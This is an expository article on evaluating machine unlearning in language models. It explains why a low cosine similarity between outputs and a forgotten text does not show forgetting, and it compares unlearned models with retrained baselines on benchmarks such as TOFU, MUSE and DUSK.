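# Why near-zero cosine similarity does not show that a language model has forgotten a text

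## What does it mean for a language model to forget a text?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training texts from a model without retraining it from scratch. Much of the demand comes from law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people require the deletion of their personal data, and authors have sued AI companies over copyrighted books in training sets. Erasing the file does not settle such a claim. *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out that information about a person can persist in a model's predictions after an organisation has deleted that person's records.

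Researchers often judge whether a model has unlearned a text by how little its output resembles that text. One measure is cosine similarity, which rates how close two texts are in meaning. How much a low score shows depends on what counts as forgetting, and the field's definition is stricter than the everyday one.

### How a model holds a text

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token given the text before it, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training adjusts the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to lower its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the training texts.

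Training on a passage raises the probability of the right next token at each step, rather than storing the passage as a document. If those probabilities climb high enough, the model can recite the passage. Because the probabilities multiply, a model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.5 would produce a particular 100-token passage about once in 10³⁰ attempts, while at 0.99 per token it would do so more than one time in three. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, under the most common definition, a model has memorised a text if some prompt leads it to reproduce the text. The survey also mentions counterfactual memorisation, which concerns the difference that a text's presence in the training data makes to the model. This second notion is closer to what unlearning is supposed to undo.

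A model can also retain the facts in a text without retaining its wording. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measures the two separately. It tests wording by giving the model the opening of a passage and comparing the model's continuation with the real one, and it tests facts by asking questions. For example, one of its news articles reports that the politician Stuart McDonald has become treasurer of the Scottish National Party. A model could correctly answer a question about what position he now holds without being able to complete any of the article's sentences as written.

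Remembering a text's wording overlaps with remembering its facts. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) warn in *TOFU* that training on one phrasing of an answer may inflate its probability above that of other correct phrasings, so they also test a paraphrase. For example, if the training text says that an author "predominantly writes" historical fiction, they check the probability of a sentence that calls historical fiction her "primary literary genre". A method that lowered the probability of only the original sentence might have removed little more than its wording.

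### The retrained model as yardstick

The forget set contains the training texts whose influence should be removed, and the retain set contains the rest. The original model was trained on both. An unlearning method changes the original model into the unlearned model. The retrained model is trained with the same procedure as the original, but only on the retain set. Some papers call it the retain, gold or oracle model.

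*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) gave an early formal definition of successful unlearning. Training usually involves chance, in the starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs on identical data produce different models and there is no single retrained model to match. The definition therefore compares distributions, meaning how probable each possible model is as an outcome. Unlearning is exact if unlearned models have the same distribution as retrained ones. Retraining from scratch satisfies this trivially, so Ginart and colleagues treat deletion as a problem of reducing the computation it requires.

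Approximate unlearning relaxes equality to closeness. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the general form: choose a measure of distance between distributions and a tolerance τ, and require that the distance between the unlearned and the retrained distributions be no more than τ. One widely used version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a published result can reveal about any one person. Write U for the unlearned model and R for the retrained one, both random. Unlearning is (ε, δ)-approximate if, for every set S of possible models,

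Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

For any property a model might have, the probability that the unlearned model has it must be at most e^ε times the probability that the retrained model has it, plus a small allowance δ. The same must hold with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, this condition is exact unlearning.

Under the second inequality, unlearned models can't be much less likely than retrained models to answer a question correctly. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and 20% of retrained models correctly answer some question about a deleted book. Then the share of unlearned models that answer it correctly must be between about 17% and 23%. A method fails the definition if its models never or always answer the question correctly.

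Yoon and colleagues note that the distance can be measured between the models' weights or only between their behaviour on a chosen set of prompts, and that several choices are reasonable as long as the comparison is with retraining. Some choices are more demanding than others, since two models can behave alike on the chosen prompts and differ elsewhere. Whether anyone can achieve or prove the stronger kinds of closeness for a large language model is a separate question.

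One reason to compare with a retrained model, rather than require silence about the text, is that a model that never saw a novel may still answer questions about it. It may have been trained on reviews of the novel, and it may guess. Lee and colleagues deleted the Harry Potter books from a training set that still contained fan wiki articles about them. Their retrained model scored 28.9 out of 100 on questions about the books, against 59.4 for the original model. The wiki articles probably explain part of the 28.9, and lucky overlap in wording would also raise the score, so a model that has forgotten the books should not be expected to score zero.

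Requiring a model to be silent about a text can also be too weak. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that has learned from unauthorised worked solutions to mathematical problems. If it later fails on exactly those problems but keeps a general skill it learned from the solutions, the data still influences it. The model should keep as much of the skill as a model retrained without the solutions would learn from the other data.

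*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) questions whether a retrained model is a desirable target. It tested a retrained model on questions from the forget set, and another language model, GPT-4o, classed 74% of the answers as hallucinations, meaning plausible but false. A person who has asked for deletion may not want a chatbot to invent a biography for them. This is a fair objection to the retrained model as a product, but the model is still a valid standard for testing whether the data's influence has gone, because a model that politely refuses to answer or gives a false biography may still have kept the true one.

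The practical obstacle to exact deletion is the amount of computation it can take. Some simple models need little. Ginart and colleagues built versions of k-means clustering, a method that sorts data points into groups, which handled deletions on average more than 100 times faster than recomputing the clusters. Large language models have no comparable shortcut once training is over, so they must be retrained from the start. Deletion requests also keep arriving. Lee and colleagues give the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart, each with a legal right to action within 30 days, so that one retraining could not serve both.

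Besides computing power, retraining requires access to the training data, which Qiu and colleagues observe that outside auditors usually lack. Yuan and colleagues add that even the company would struggle to find every passage in a huge corpus related to what the model should forget. One family of techniques, SISA, divides the data into parts and saves copies of the model during training, so that retraining can start from a copy that was not trained on the forget set. This guarantees forgetting, but only if the developer planned for it before training began.

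### Two benchmarks with an affordable reference

Researchers avoid retraining from scratch by making the material to be forgotten small and recent. They take an existing model, called the base model, and fine-tune it (train it further) on a small new dataset. To get the retrained model, they go back to the base model and fine-tune it on the same dataset without the forget set. This repeats only the last stage of training, which takes the least compute.

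TOFU, a benchmark by Maini and colleagues, works this way with invented authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 of them, on topics such as birthplace, parents' occupations, prizes and books. A looser first prompt produced authors mostly born in the 1970s, with book titles full of "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". Maini and colleagues then fixed the authors' attributes in advance, to reduce the risk that patterns from the base models' earlier training would leak into the data. The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10%).

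Two base models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, learned the 4,000 pairs in five passes. On samples from this data, Llama's ROUGE-L score rose from 0.36 to 0.98. ROUGE-L measures word overlap by the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Maini and colleagues judge forgetting by a statistical test of whether the unlearned and retrained models give similar relative probabilities to true and false answers. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

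MUSE uses real texts, and more of them. One half consists of BBC news articles from after August 2023, split at random into a forget set of 0.8 million tokens, a retain set of 1.6 million and a further set that no model trains on. The other half uses the Harry Potter novels as its forget set and the fan wiki as its retain set. Lee and colleagues chose base models of about 7 billion parameters that had not been trained on the material. Llama-2 came out before the news articles did, and ICLM-7B, used for the novels, had no Harry Potter books in its training data. Besides wording and facts, the benchmark tests whether an outsider can tell that the forget set was in the training data, how well the model still performs on the retain set, and how well it handles large or repeated deletions.

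Both designs involve a compromise. Yuan and colleagues call TOFU's reference a surrogate because the base model's original training is never repeated. The original model also learned the forget set near the end of its training, over a few passes. A text that appeared early in a commercial model's training, perhaps in many copies and alongside much commentary, could be harder to remove, so success on TOFU or MUSE is weak evidence that a method would work on such a text.

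### What the common methods change

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed reversing the sign of the update for the forget set, so that each step makes the text less probable. This is meant to undo the original training, but the loss has no upper limit, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the model soon starts producing gibberish.

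Their own method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), minimises (2/β) · log(1 + (p/q)^β) for each answer in the forget set, where p is the probability that the model being trained gives the answer, q is the original model's probability, and β is a setting. The push against an answer starts as strong as in gradient ascent and weakens slowly as p falls below q. With β at 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues used, nearly a fifth of the push remains when the answer has become ten billion times less probable.

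Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) intervenes earlier in the computation. *The WMDP Benchmark*, a 2024 paper on hazardous knowledge in biology and computer security, used it to make models worse at answering dangerous questions. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes RMU as pushing the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) on forget-set texts towards a random direction, while keeping its activations on other texts close to their original values. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows that this makes the model less confident in its next token, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

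Training a model to refuse is ordinary fine-tuning on new answers. Maini and colleagues paired each question in the forget set with one of a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer", and trained the model on these pairs and the retain set at the same time to protect its other knowledge.

The forget-set objectives of gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training depend only on the output probabilities of certain words. RMU's objective applies to the activations, but it pushes them toward a random direction rather than toward those a retrained model would have. Yoon and colleagues accordingly class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, RMU as obfuscation and refusal training as a matter of policy. They hold that none of these methods guarantees, in general, the equivalence that defines unlearning.

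That classification may be a little unfair to gradient ascent. Its inventors did want to reverse the effect of the data, and according to Zhang and colleagues, it may bring the model closer to the retrained one for a while before overshooting. Still, the method's objective doesn't specify when to stop. Lee and colleagues could end each run when the model's performance on the retain set dropped below that of the retrained model, but a company without a retrained model can't use this stopping rule.

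Their results on the news articles show that a method of this type can work unevenly. When they combined NPO with continued training on the retain set, the score for reproducing the articles' wording fell from 58.4 to 1.2, far below the retrained model's 20.8. The score for answering questions about the same articles fell only from 63.9 to 54.6, while the retrained model, whose training data excluded them, scored 33.1.

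## How is similarity to a forgotten text computed, and what does zero mean?

A cosine score summarizes a model's answers about the forget set as one number between 0 and 1. Yuan and colleagues introduced it, along with two other measures, because most earlier studies had judged the output of unlearned models by ROUGE-L alone. The score depends heavily on the choice of reference text and encoder.

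### From an answer to a score

The evaluator first chooses a prompt. In TOFU this is a question about one of the invented authors, and in a test on books or articles it can be the opening of a passage. The model then generates one answer, usually by taking the most probable token at each step. Other answers the model might give if it sampled from its probabilities don't affect the score.

Next, an encoder converts the answer and a reference text into embeddings. Yuan and colleagues used paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model from the Sentence-BERT family. Encoders of this kind learn from pairs of sentences to give similar lists of numbers to sentences with similar meanings. A typical embedding has a few hundred numbers, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b is

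cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of the arrow, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². The cosine is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Doubling every number in an embedding makes no difference, because this changes the arrow's length and not its direction.

Finally, the evaluator sets negative values to zero and averages over the N prompts. With E standing for the encoder, the score is

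cosine score = (1/N) · Σ max(0, cos(E(outputᵢ), E(referenceᵢ)))

To see how the cosine behaves, suppose an encoder gives each text only three numbers and the reference text has the embedding (3, 4, 0), whose length is 5.

| Model's output | Embedding | Sum of products | Length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase of the reference | (4, 3, 0) | 24 | 5 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| An unrelated text | (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 5 | 0/25 = 0 |
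| The reference followed by long filler | (3, 4, 12) | 25 | 13 | 25/65 ≈ 0.38 |

The last output contains the whole reference, and its embedding still has the reference's 3 and 4, but the filler changes the embedding's direction and lowers the score to 0.38. If the filler coordinate were 100 instead of 12, the score would be 0.05. Real encoders don't keep filler in a separate coordinate, but many average over a text's tokens, so a leaked sentence changes the embedding of a long output less than that of a short one. Many also cut off their input at a maximum length, so anything the model recites after that point can't affect the score.

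Averaging over prompts can also hide leaks. If a model reproduced 15 of 300 answers word for word and scored zero on the rest, its average would be 0.05. Something similar may have happened on a smaller scale when Yuan and colleagues applied refusal training, combined with a term that protects the answers in the retain set, to the largest TOFU forget set. The cosine score fell to 0.08, but a separate classifier judged that five of the 300 answers sampled from the set's 400 questions, or 1.67%, still implied the true answer. Anyone worried about a particular person's data would want to see the highest individual scores as well as the mean.

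### Which two texts?

Papers use "cosine similarity" for several different comparisons. Yuan and colleagues compare a model's outputs for the same prompt before and after unlearning. Their score therefore measures how much the answer has changed, whether or not the original answer was correct. If the original model gave a wrong answer and the unlearned model repeats it, the score is 1 even though nothing has leaked.

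A model should score exactly 1 on this version before unlearning. When Yuan and colleagues compared Llama-3 with itself on questions about real people, it scored 0.9875, presumably because a few answers differed the second time.

Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026) state in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* that they follow this set-up, but their formula compares the output with the true answer. Their score therefore measures closeness in meaning to a correct answer, and an original model that often answers wrongly will start well below 1. On TOFU, the scores from the two versions should nearly agree for the forget set, because the original model has learned to give the true answers almost word for word. The two versions can differ a great deal for a model that learned its facts from the open web.

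One of Yuan and colleagues' questions about real people asks for the nationality of the film director Dario Argento. The short reference answer is "Dario Argento is Italian," while Llama-3's original answer also gives his professions and his date and place of birth. An unlearned model that replied only "He is Italian" would still reveal the answer. That reply would probably score high against the short reference and noticeably lower against the original answer, which is mostly about other things.

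For books and articles, MUSE and *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) use ROUGE-L to compare the model's continuation of a passage with the real one. Cosine similarity between embeddings of the two continuations would mostly measure whether the model stays on the passage's subject, which the opening already reveals.

Some recent work uses the cosine score only to check for damage to the rest of the model. Zare Zade and colleagues compute the before-and-after version on the retain set, where a high score is desirable, and leave it out of their measure of forgetting. In *GRACE*, Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) likewise include the cosine score in their measure of the model's usefulness and judge forgetting by ROUGE-L and the probability of the true answer.

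Cosine similarity can also compare quantities inside the language model, without an encoder or a generated answer. *GRACE* calculates cosines between gradients, the lists of numbers that indicate how training on an example would change the model's weights, to find examples that belong in the forget set. Other researchers compare a model's activations before and after unlearning. A low cosine between activations means that they now point in a different direction. It does not show that the output has become dissimilar to the forgotten text, nor does a low cosine between outputs show that the activations have changed much.

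### The floor under the score

A text that has nothing to do with the reference can still score above zero. The unrelated text in the three-number example scored zero by construction. Suppose the encoder adds a fourth number, 5, to the embedding of every text, perhaps because all the texts are grammatical English sentences. The reference becomes (3, 4, 0, 5) and the unrelated text becomes (0, 0, 5, 5). Their cosine is now 25/50, or 0.5, although they have no more in common than before. The paraphrase, now (4, 3, 0, 5), scores 0.98. Many encoders have a shared direction like this and give unrelated texts a positive score. The size of that score depends on the encoder, so 0.2 could be near the bottom of the range for one encoder and a sign of real similarity for another.

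Setting negative cosines to zero also raises the average. Yuan and colleagues did this because they needed every measure to lie between 0 and 1 so that they could combine them. If four unrelated pairs have cosines of 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, their average is 0, but it rises to 0.075 when the negative values are set to zero. The score can be exactly zero only if no pair has a positive cosine.

The floor also depends on the reference texts. For example, Yuan and colleagues report two models that were ruined by training meant to make them forget the largest TOFU forget set. The first was trained with gradient ascent and a penalty for drifting from the original model on the retain set. Its ROUGE-L score was zero on every set of questions, and its output had no variety at all. It still had a cosine score of 0.062 on the retain set's invented authors, 0.037 on real authors and 0.016 on general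 facts about the world. The second, trained to prefer refusals to true answers, refused almost everything. It scored 0.057, 0.027 and 0.012 on the same three sets.

Neither model revealed more about invented authors than about world facts, yet the scores differ by a factor of four or five. The question sets differ in topic and probably in the length of the original answers, and we can't separate the two effects from these figures. But the figures do show that a fall from 0.06 to 0.02 may reflect only a change of questions.

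Small differences can mislead even on a single set of questions. Entropy maximisation, Yuan and colleagues' method for making a model's answers uninformative, trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over the whole vocabulary. On the largest forget set, it produced strings of random characters and word fragments, with a cosine score of 0.091. Ordinary refusal training scored 0.045, which would make the gibberish twice as close to the original answers as "I don't know". One sample of the gibberish, in reply to a question about the occupations of an author's parents, contained the word "occupations". Fragments like this may account for part of the difference, but they are little evidence that the model remembers what the parents did.

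For this encoder, refusals and nonsense score close to zero. Fluent wrong answers tend to score higher because they usually repeat the name and the topic in the question. An evaluator can estimate a more realistic floor than zero by pairing each output with the reference answer to a different question of the same kind. If the matched pairs score no higher than these shuffled ones, the outputs contain little that is specific to their references, as far as the encoder can detect. Without such a baseline, a score is hard to interpret unless it is very high. The evaluator still needs a comparison with a retrained model, whose score would also include what it can infer from the question and the retain set.

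### What cosine and ROUGE-L each miss

Yuan and colleagues compute ROUGE-L as recall, dividing the length of the longest shared word sequence, which may have gaps, by the number of words in the true answer. This measure can give paraphrases low scores. If the true answer is "Her father was a civil engineer" and the model replies "Her dad designed bridges and roads for a living", only "her" and "a" match, so the recall is 2/6, or 0.33, although the reply contains nearly all the information. A good encoder would place these two sentences close together. This is the main advantage of cosine similarity for detecting leaks, since a model that has lost the exact wording of a text may still be able to restate it.

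The measures also treat extra text differently, which is the case Yuan and colleagues had in mind when they proposed theirs. One of their unlearned models correctly placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris and then repeated the word "work" over and over. Its ROUGE-L recall was 1 because the output contained the true answer, "Paris". Adding text after a correct answer cannot lower recall, but irrelevant additions generally lower the cosine.

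This makes cosine similarity the better measure on the retain set, where rambling is a sign that the model has been damaged. The same property is a defect on the forget set, because a model that states a private fact and then rambles has still leaked the whole fact. ROUGE-L recall registers the leak, but the cosine score may not. The ROUGE-L score in MUSE lacks this advantage because it is an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's own words that match. If a model recites a ten-word sentence and adds forty other words, its recall is 1, its precision is 0.2 and its F1 score is 0.33.

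Cosine similarity is weakest on names and numbers. One TOFU question asks for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a given date. The true answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. After unlearning with NPO, a model answered that the author was called Fatima Al-Sabah, and repeated the place and date from the question. The name is wrong, and it was all the question asked for, but the answer's embedding should still be close to that of the original answer because the subject, city and birthday are right.

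To detect such errors, Yuan and colleagues use an entailment score, the share of outputs that a classifier judges to imply the true answer. On TOFU's retain set they reverse the direction and test whether the true answer implies the output, so that made-up additions lower the score. When they used NPO together with continued training on the retain set to remove the smallest TOFU forget set, the average cosine was 0.77 and the entailment score only 0.28. For questions about real people, the scores were 0.58 and 0.07. They conclude that models unlearned with NPO tend to give relevant but incorrect answers. A reader could easily mistake a cosine of 0.58 for a partial leak, but most of the similarity may come from repeating the question and staying on topic.

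The classifier behind the entailment score had trouble with meaningless strings, so Yuan and colleagues automatically counted any output with a ROUGE-L score below 0.1 as not implying the truth. This rule could also reject a correct paraphrase that shares almost no words with the true answer.

Negation is a problem for the same reason as names. "She won the prize" and "She never won the prize" share nearly all their words, and sentence encoders often give them similar embeddings even though they have opposite meanings. ROUGE-L also misses the difference, because the second sentence contains every word of the first in order and so has a recall of 1. Word overlap doesn't help much with numbers either. Another unlearned model answered that the invented author Yevgeny Grimkov had published five novels, when the true answer was nine. Seven of the eight words in the true answer match, for a recall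 of 0.88.

When the forget set consists of personal data, the sensitive part of an answer is often a single name, date or number. Changing that item barely affects cosine similarity or ROUGE-L, so an evaluator would do better to search the output for it directly. The two scores are more useful for a novel or a news article, where the concern is the gist or a long stretch of wording, and they complement each other.

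### From the cosine to Forget Efficacy

Papers often report a combined figure instead of the cosine. Yuan and colleagues use Forget Efficacy, which is 1 minus the average of five measures on the forget set. Three of these (ROUGE-L recall, the cosine score and the entailment score) depend on the text that the model generates. The other two use the model's probabilities. One is the average probability it gives to the tokens of the true answer. The other is 1 − min(TR, 1/TR), where TR, the truth ratio, is the average probability of several altered, false answers divided by the probability of a correct paraphrase. This measure is zero when those two probabilities are equal.

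Two of their results on the largest TOFU forget set show how little the cosine can contribute:

| Method | ROUGE-L | Probability | Truth-ratio term | Cosine | Entailment | Forget Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training that protects other answers | 0.043 | 0.696 | 0.445 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.743 |
| Entropy maximisation | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.112 | 0.091 | 0.003 | 0.949 |

The cosine scores are almost the same, and the refusing model looks slightly better on this measure alone. Two thirds of the gap in Forget Efficacy comes from the probability of the true answer, which is 0.70 per token for the refusing model and 0.01 for the other. Even so, 0.743 may seem a good score for a model that still assigns the true answers such a high probability.

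Llama-3 had a Forget Efficacy of 0.30 on the questions about real people before Yuan and colleagues had removed anything, so the scale does not start at zero either. Bushipaka and colleagues also started from 0.30 in the sampling study, but their formula averages only ROUGE-L, probability and cosine. The cosine therefore has a weight of one third, compared with one fifth in Yuan and colleagues' formula, and the generated text determines two thirds of the result. Under Bushipaka and colleagues' formula, a model that refused every question and scored zero on ROUGE-L and cosine would have a Forget Efficacy of 0.67, even if it gave every token of the true answers a probability of 1.

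Zare Zade and colleagues use the name Forget Efficacy for yet another measure. They leave out the cosine, add a measure of how varied the output is, and take a harmonic mean, which one very low component can pull down almost to zero. As printed, their formula also reverses the direction of the truth-ratio term in Yuan and colleagues' formula. When they tested the two methods in the table on the same forget set, refusal training scored 0.61 and entropy maximisation 0.46, the reverse of the order in the table. They trained their own models, which may explain some of the change, but Forget Efficacy values from two papers are not comparable unless the formulas match.

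## What does it mean when an unlearned model scores above a retrained one?

A model can score well above zero on a text it has never seen. Yuan and colleagues found that a retrained model's answers about the authors in TOFU's forget set had an average ROUGE-L recall of 0.41 with the true answers, even though GPT-4o judged most of the model's answers to be hallucinations.

The retrained model's reply about the parents of an author called Hsiao Yun-Hwa shows where such overlap comes from. The true answer is that her father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed. The reply was that her father is a makeup artist and her mother a research scientist. Both occupations are wrong, yet eight of the true answer's 21 words occur in the reply in the same order, which gives a recall of 0.38. Three of the eight are the parts of the author's name, which was in the question, and words like "father"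 and "mother" would appear in almost any answer.

On TOFU, refusal training and entropy maximisation lowered ROUGE-L to about 0.04, while a model retrained without the forget set scores about 0.41. A method under-unlearns if it leaves more trace of the forget set than the retrained model has, and over-unlearns if it pushes the model's behaviour past the retrained model's. A score of 0.04 fits over-unlearning, so ranking it above 0.41 simply because it is lower would be a mistake.

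### Cosine scores beside a retrained model

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) report cosine scores for a retrained model and nine unlearned ones on DUSK, a benchmark in which the forget set and the retain set share some facts. For example, a newspaper may want a model to forget its report of an earthquake that Wikipedia also describes. A model retrained without the report would still be able to describe the earthquake, but not in the newspaper's wording.

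GPT-4 generated 120 fictional professors for the benchmark, with 20 questions and answers about each, covering details such as birthplace, office number and hobby. Its first drafts were repetitive, and nearly 40% of them had the year 2010 as the answer to one question. Jeung and colleagues revised the prompts four times to make the answers more varied, which makes it harder for a model to score well by guessing. GPT-4 then described each professor in five styles: a career timeline, a magazine feature, an interview, a news story and a list.

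These profiles make up five documents. Sixty professors appear in all five, in a different style each time. The other sixty are split evenly, twelve to a document, and each document contains all five versions of its twelve professors' profiles. One document is the forget set, and a model that forgets it should lose the twelve professors found only there and keep the other 108, including Tadao Miyashimizu, whose hobby of ikebana (Japanese flower arranging) comes up in every document.

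Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for five passes on all five documents to get the original model, and on the four not meant to be forgotten to get the retrained model. They then applied nine unlearning methods to the original model. Six are versions of gradient ascent and NPO, each used in three ways: alone, with continued training on the retain set, and with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on the retain set. The other three are RMU, the task-vector method and task arithmetic for unlearning (TAU). The task-vector method trains the original model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. TAU first applies gradient ascent to the examples that the model has memorised most strongly, then does a similar subtraction.

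Unlearning methods work at different speeds, so comparing them requires a stopping rule. Jeung and colleagues ended each run after the first pass in which the score on facts found only in the retain set fell below 70. TAU needed one pass and RMU needed thirty. This rule was meant to make the damage comparable, but it also means that every unlearned model had lost at least 15 points on these facts, which the retrained model kept.

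As in MUSE, they tested whether each model remembered the wording by having it continue passages from the forget set, and whether it remembered the facts by asking it questions. They scored the answers by ROUGE-L, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Cosine score | ROUGE-L (F1) | Facts only in the forget set | Facts only in the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.911 | 0.638 | 83.8 | 88.7 |
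| NPO | 0.829 | 0.405 | 43.0 | 69.6 |
| RMU | 0.829 | 0.445 | 55.1 | 64.0 |
| **Retrained** | **0.781** | **0.355** | **5.2** | **84.8** |
| Task vector | 0.761 | 0.333 | 35.3 | 69.1 |
| NPO, drift penalty | 0.718 | 0.297 | 30.4 | 52.8 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.716 | 0.299 | 27.1 | 51.1 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.708 | 0.263 | 38.2 | 63.6 |
| Gradient ascent, drift penalty | 0.686 | 0.271 | 24.9 | 57.4 |
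| Gradient ascent | 0.627 | 0.225 | 24.3 | 52.5 |
| TAU | 0.320 | 0.125 | 27.5 | 50.7 |

The retrained model's cosine score is 0.78, not near zero, because the opening of a passage shows whom it is about and the model was trained on other documents about most of these professors. Two unlearned models, NPO and RMU, score above it, and seven score below. Jeung and colleagues take the two high scores as a sign that these methods did not fully remove the forget set's wording. On ROUGE-L, two unlearned models also score above the retrained model and seven below.

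The factual questions reveal much more retained knowledge. GPT-4 was told to keep each answer to a single word or compound noun, so a model gains little by copying the question or the usual sentence pattern. This is probably why the retrained model scores only 5.2 here, compared with 0.41 out of 1 for the full-sentence answers in TOFU. All nine unlearned models score at least 24.3. NPO and RMU score highest, as their cosines would suggest, but the seven models with cosines below the baseline also score far higher than the retrained model. TAU has by far the lowest cosine in the table, 0.32, but its score on the forgotten facts is still five times the retrained model's.

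A retrained model can also be the reference for other kinds of cosine. *EASE* (2026) tests unlearning in models that match images with captions, and computes the cosine between the model's own embeddings of an image and its caption. The aim is to bring the cosine of forgotten pairs to the level of a retrained model, not to zero. The study plots every pair for the original, unlearned and retrained models.

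### From a higher score to remaining influence

If unlearning worked perfectly, the unlearned model would be like a retrained one, and its score would fall in the range typical of retrained models. A score that retrained models rarely reach is therefore evidence that unlearning was incomplete or went wrong.

We can attribute the extra similarity to residual memorisation (influence of the forget set that a retrained model would not have) only if we also assume that it is left over from the original model. That assumption is natural in DUSK, where the original model scored 0.911 and NPO and RMU each lowered the score by about 63% of the distance to the retrained model's 0.781. It would be a strange coincidence if they had removed all of the forget set's influence and the remaining similarity had come from another source.

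*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) briefly trained unlearned models further and measured how much of the forgotten material returned. The cosine score correlated at 0.995 with a measure of whether the forgotten keywords reappeared, and at 0.997 with the verdicts of a language model acting as judge. In this setting, a rise in the cosine was a very good sign that the material was coming back. But the correlations would be the same if every cosine were 0.3 higher, so we can't use them to work out what score to expect when the material is gone.

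An unlearned model could also score above the retrained one because of the style of its answers. Suppose the reference answer is a full sentence, and the unlearned model replies in a full sentence while the retrained model replies "civil engineer". The unlearned model could score higher without knowing anything more. This is less likely in DUSK, because the retain set still describes 48 professors in the forget document's main style, so the retrained model has had a chance to learn it. If the unlearned model learned a style only from the forget set, that style is itself a remnant of the data, though perhaps not one that a person asking for deletion would care about.

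Shuffling the references, so that each answer is compared with the reference for a different question, can separate style from content. Suppose the unlearned model scores 0.09 against the matching references and 0.05 against the shuffled ones, while the retrained model scores 0.06 and 0.02. The unlearned model is 0.03 higher in both comparisons, so its excess does not depend on the particular facts and probably comes from style. If both models instead scored 0.02 against the shuffled references, with the matching scores unchanged, the excess would be specific to the right answers.

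Length can have a similar effect. Long irrelevant additions lower the cosine, so a retrained model that produces them could score below an unlearned model that stops sooner, even if both contain equally little information about the text. ROUGE-L recall and precision count the same shared words, so the ratio of recall to precision roughly estimates the output's length relative to the real text. Calculated from the averages reported in DUSK, this ratio is about 1.03 for the retrained model, 1.04 for NPO and 1.01 for RMU. Their continuations were about equally long, so length is unlikely to explain the unlearned models' higher scores.

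Knowledge from pretraining is a poor explanation for an unlearned model scoring above the retrained one, though it explains a score above zero well. Both models start from the same base model, so both have access to whatever it knew. But if the base model had already learned the forget set, the retrained model would know it too, and the baseline would be too high. An unlearned model could then match the baseline and still know the text. Using invented professors avoids this problem, and MUSE avoids it by choosing base models that had not seen the books or articles.

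The comparison is invalid if the two models come from different base models or receive different amounts of fine-tuning. A retrained model built on an older base model might contain less information about the subject or produce less fluent text, which could make any unlearned model appear to have retained too much.

### A range instead of a single baseline

Retrained models get different scores because training involves chance. Suppose an evaluator trains five models on the retain set and gets cosine scores of 0.048, 0.054, 0.060, 0.064 and 0.074. Their mean is 0.06 and their standard deviation is about 0.01. An unlearned model that scores 0.065 is half a standard deviation above the mean. One of the retrained models scores higher and another scores almost the same, so chance is enough to explain its score. A score of 0.09, by contrast, is three standard deviations above the mean and higher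 than all five.

If the scores follow a bell curve with exactly this mean and spread, only about one retrained model in 740 would score above 0.09. But five models are too few to know the mean and spread exactly. Allowing for that uncertainty, the range that should contain the next retrained model's score 95% of the time runs from 0.03 to 0.09, so a score of 0.09 is at its edge. With twenty models and the same mean and spread, the range would narrow to about 0.04 to 0.08. The evaluator would have good reason to investigate a score of 0.09 after five runs, and much stronger reason after twenty.

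Several runs are practical for small models. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) reports fine-tuning a Llama model with about a billion parameters on TOFU in roughly ten minutes. The paper also warns that intervals based on the bell curve can be unreliable for proportions close to 0 or 1. Intervals for cosine scores near zero are likely to have the same problem because evaluators replace negative values with zero, so showing the individual scores as well is safer.

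The result of unlearning also varies, often more than the result of retraining. In tests on image classifiers, Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 original models and ran each unlearning method ten times on each. For most methods, the choice of original model affected the result more than randomness in the unlearning run did, and retrained models varied less than unlearned ones. A small test on TOFU, with five original models, also found large differences for some methods, including gradient ascent. It measured the model's usefulness and TOFU's statistical comparison with a retrained model, so it doesn't show how much a cosine score would vary.

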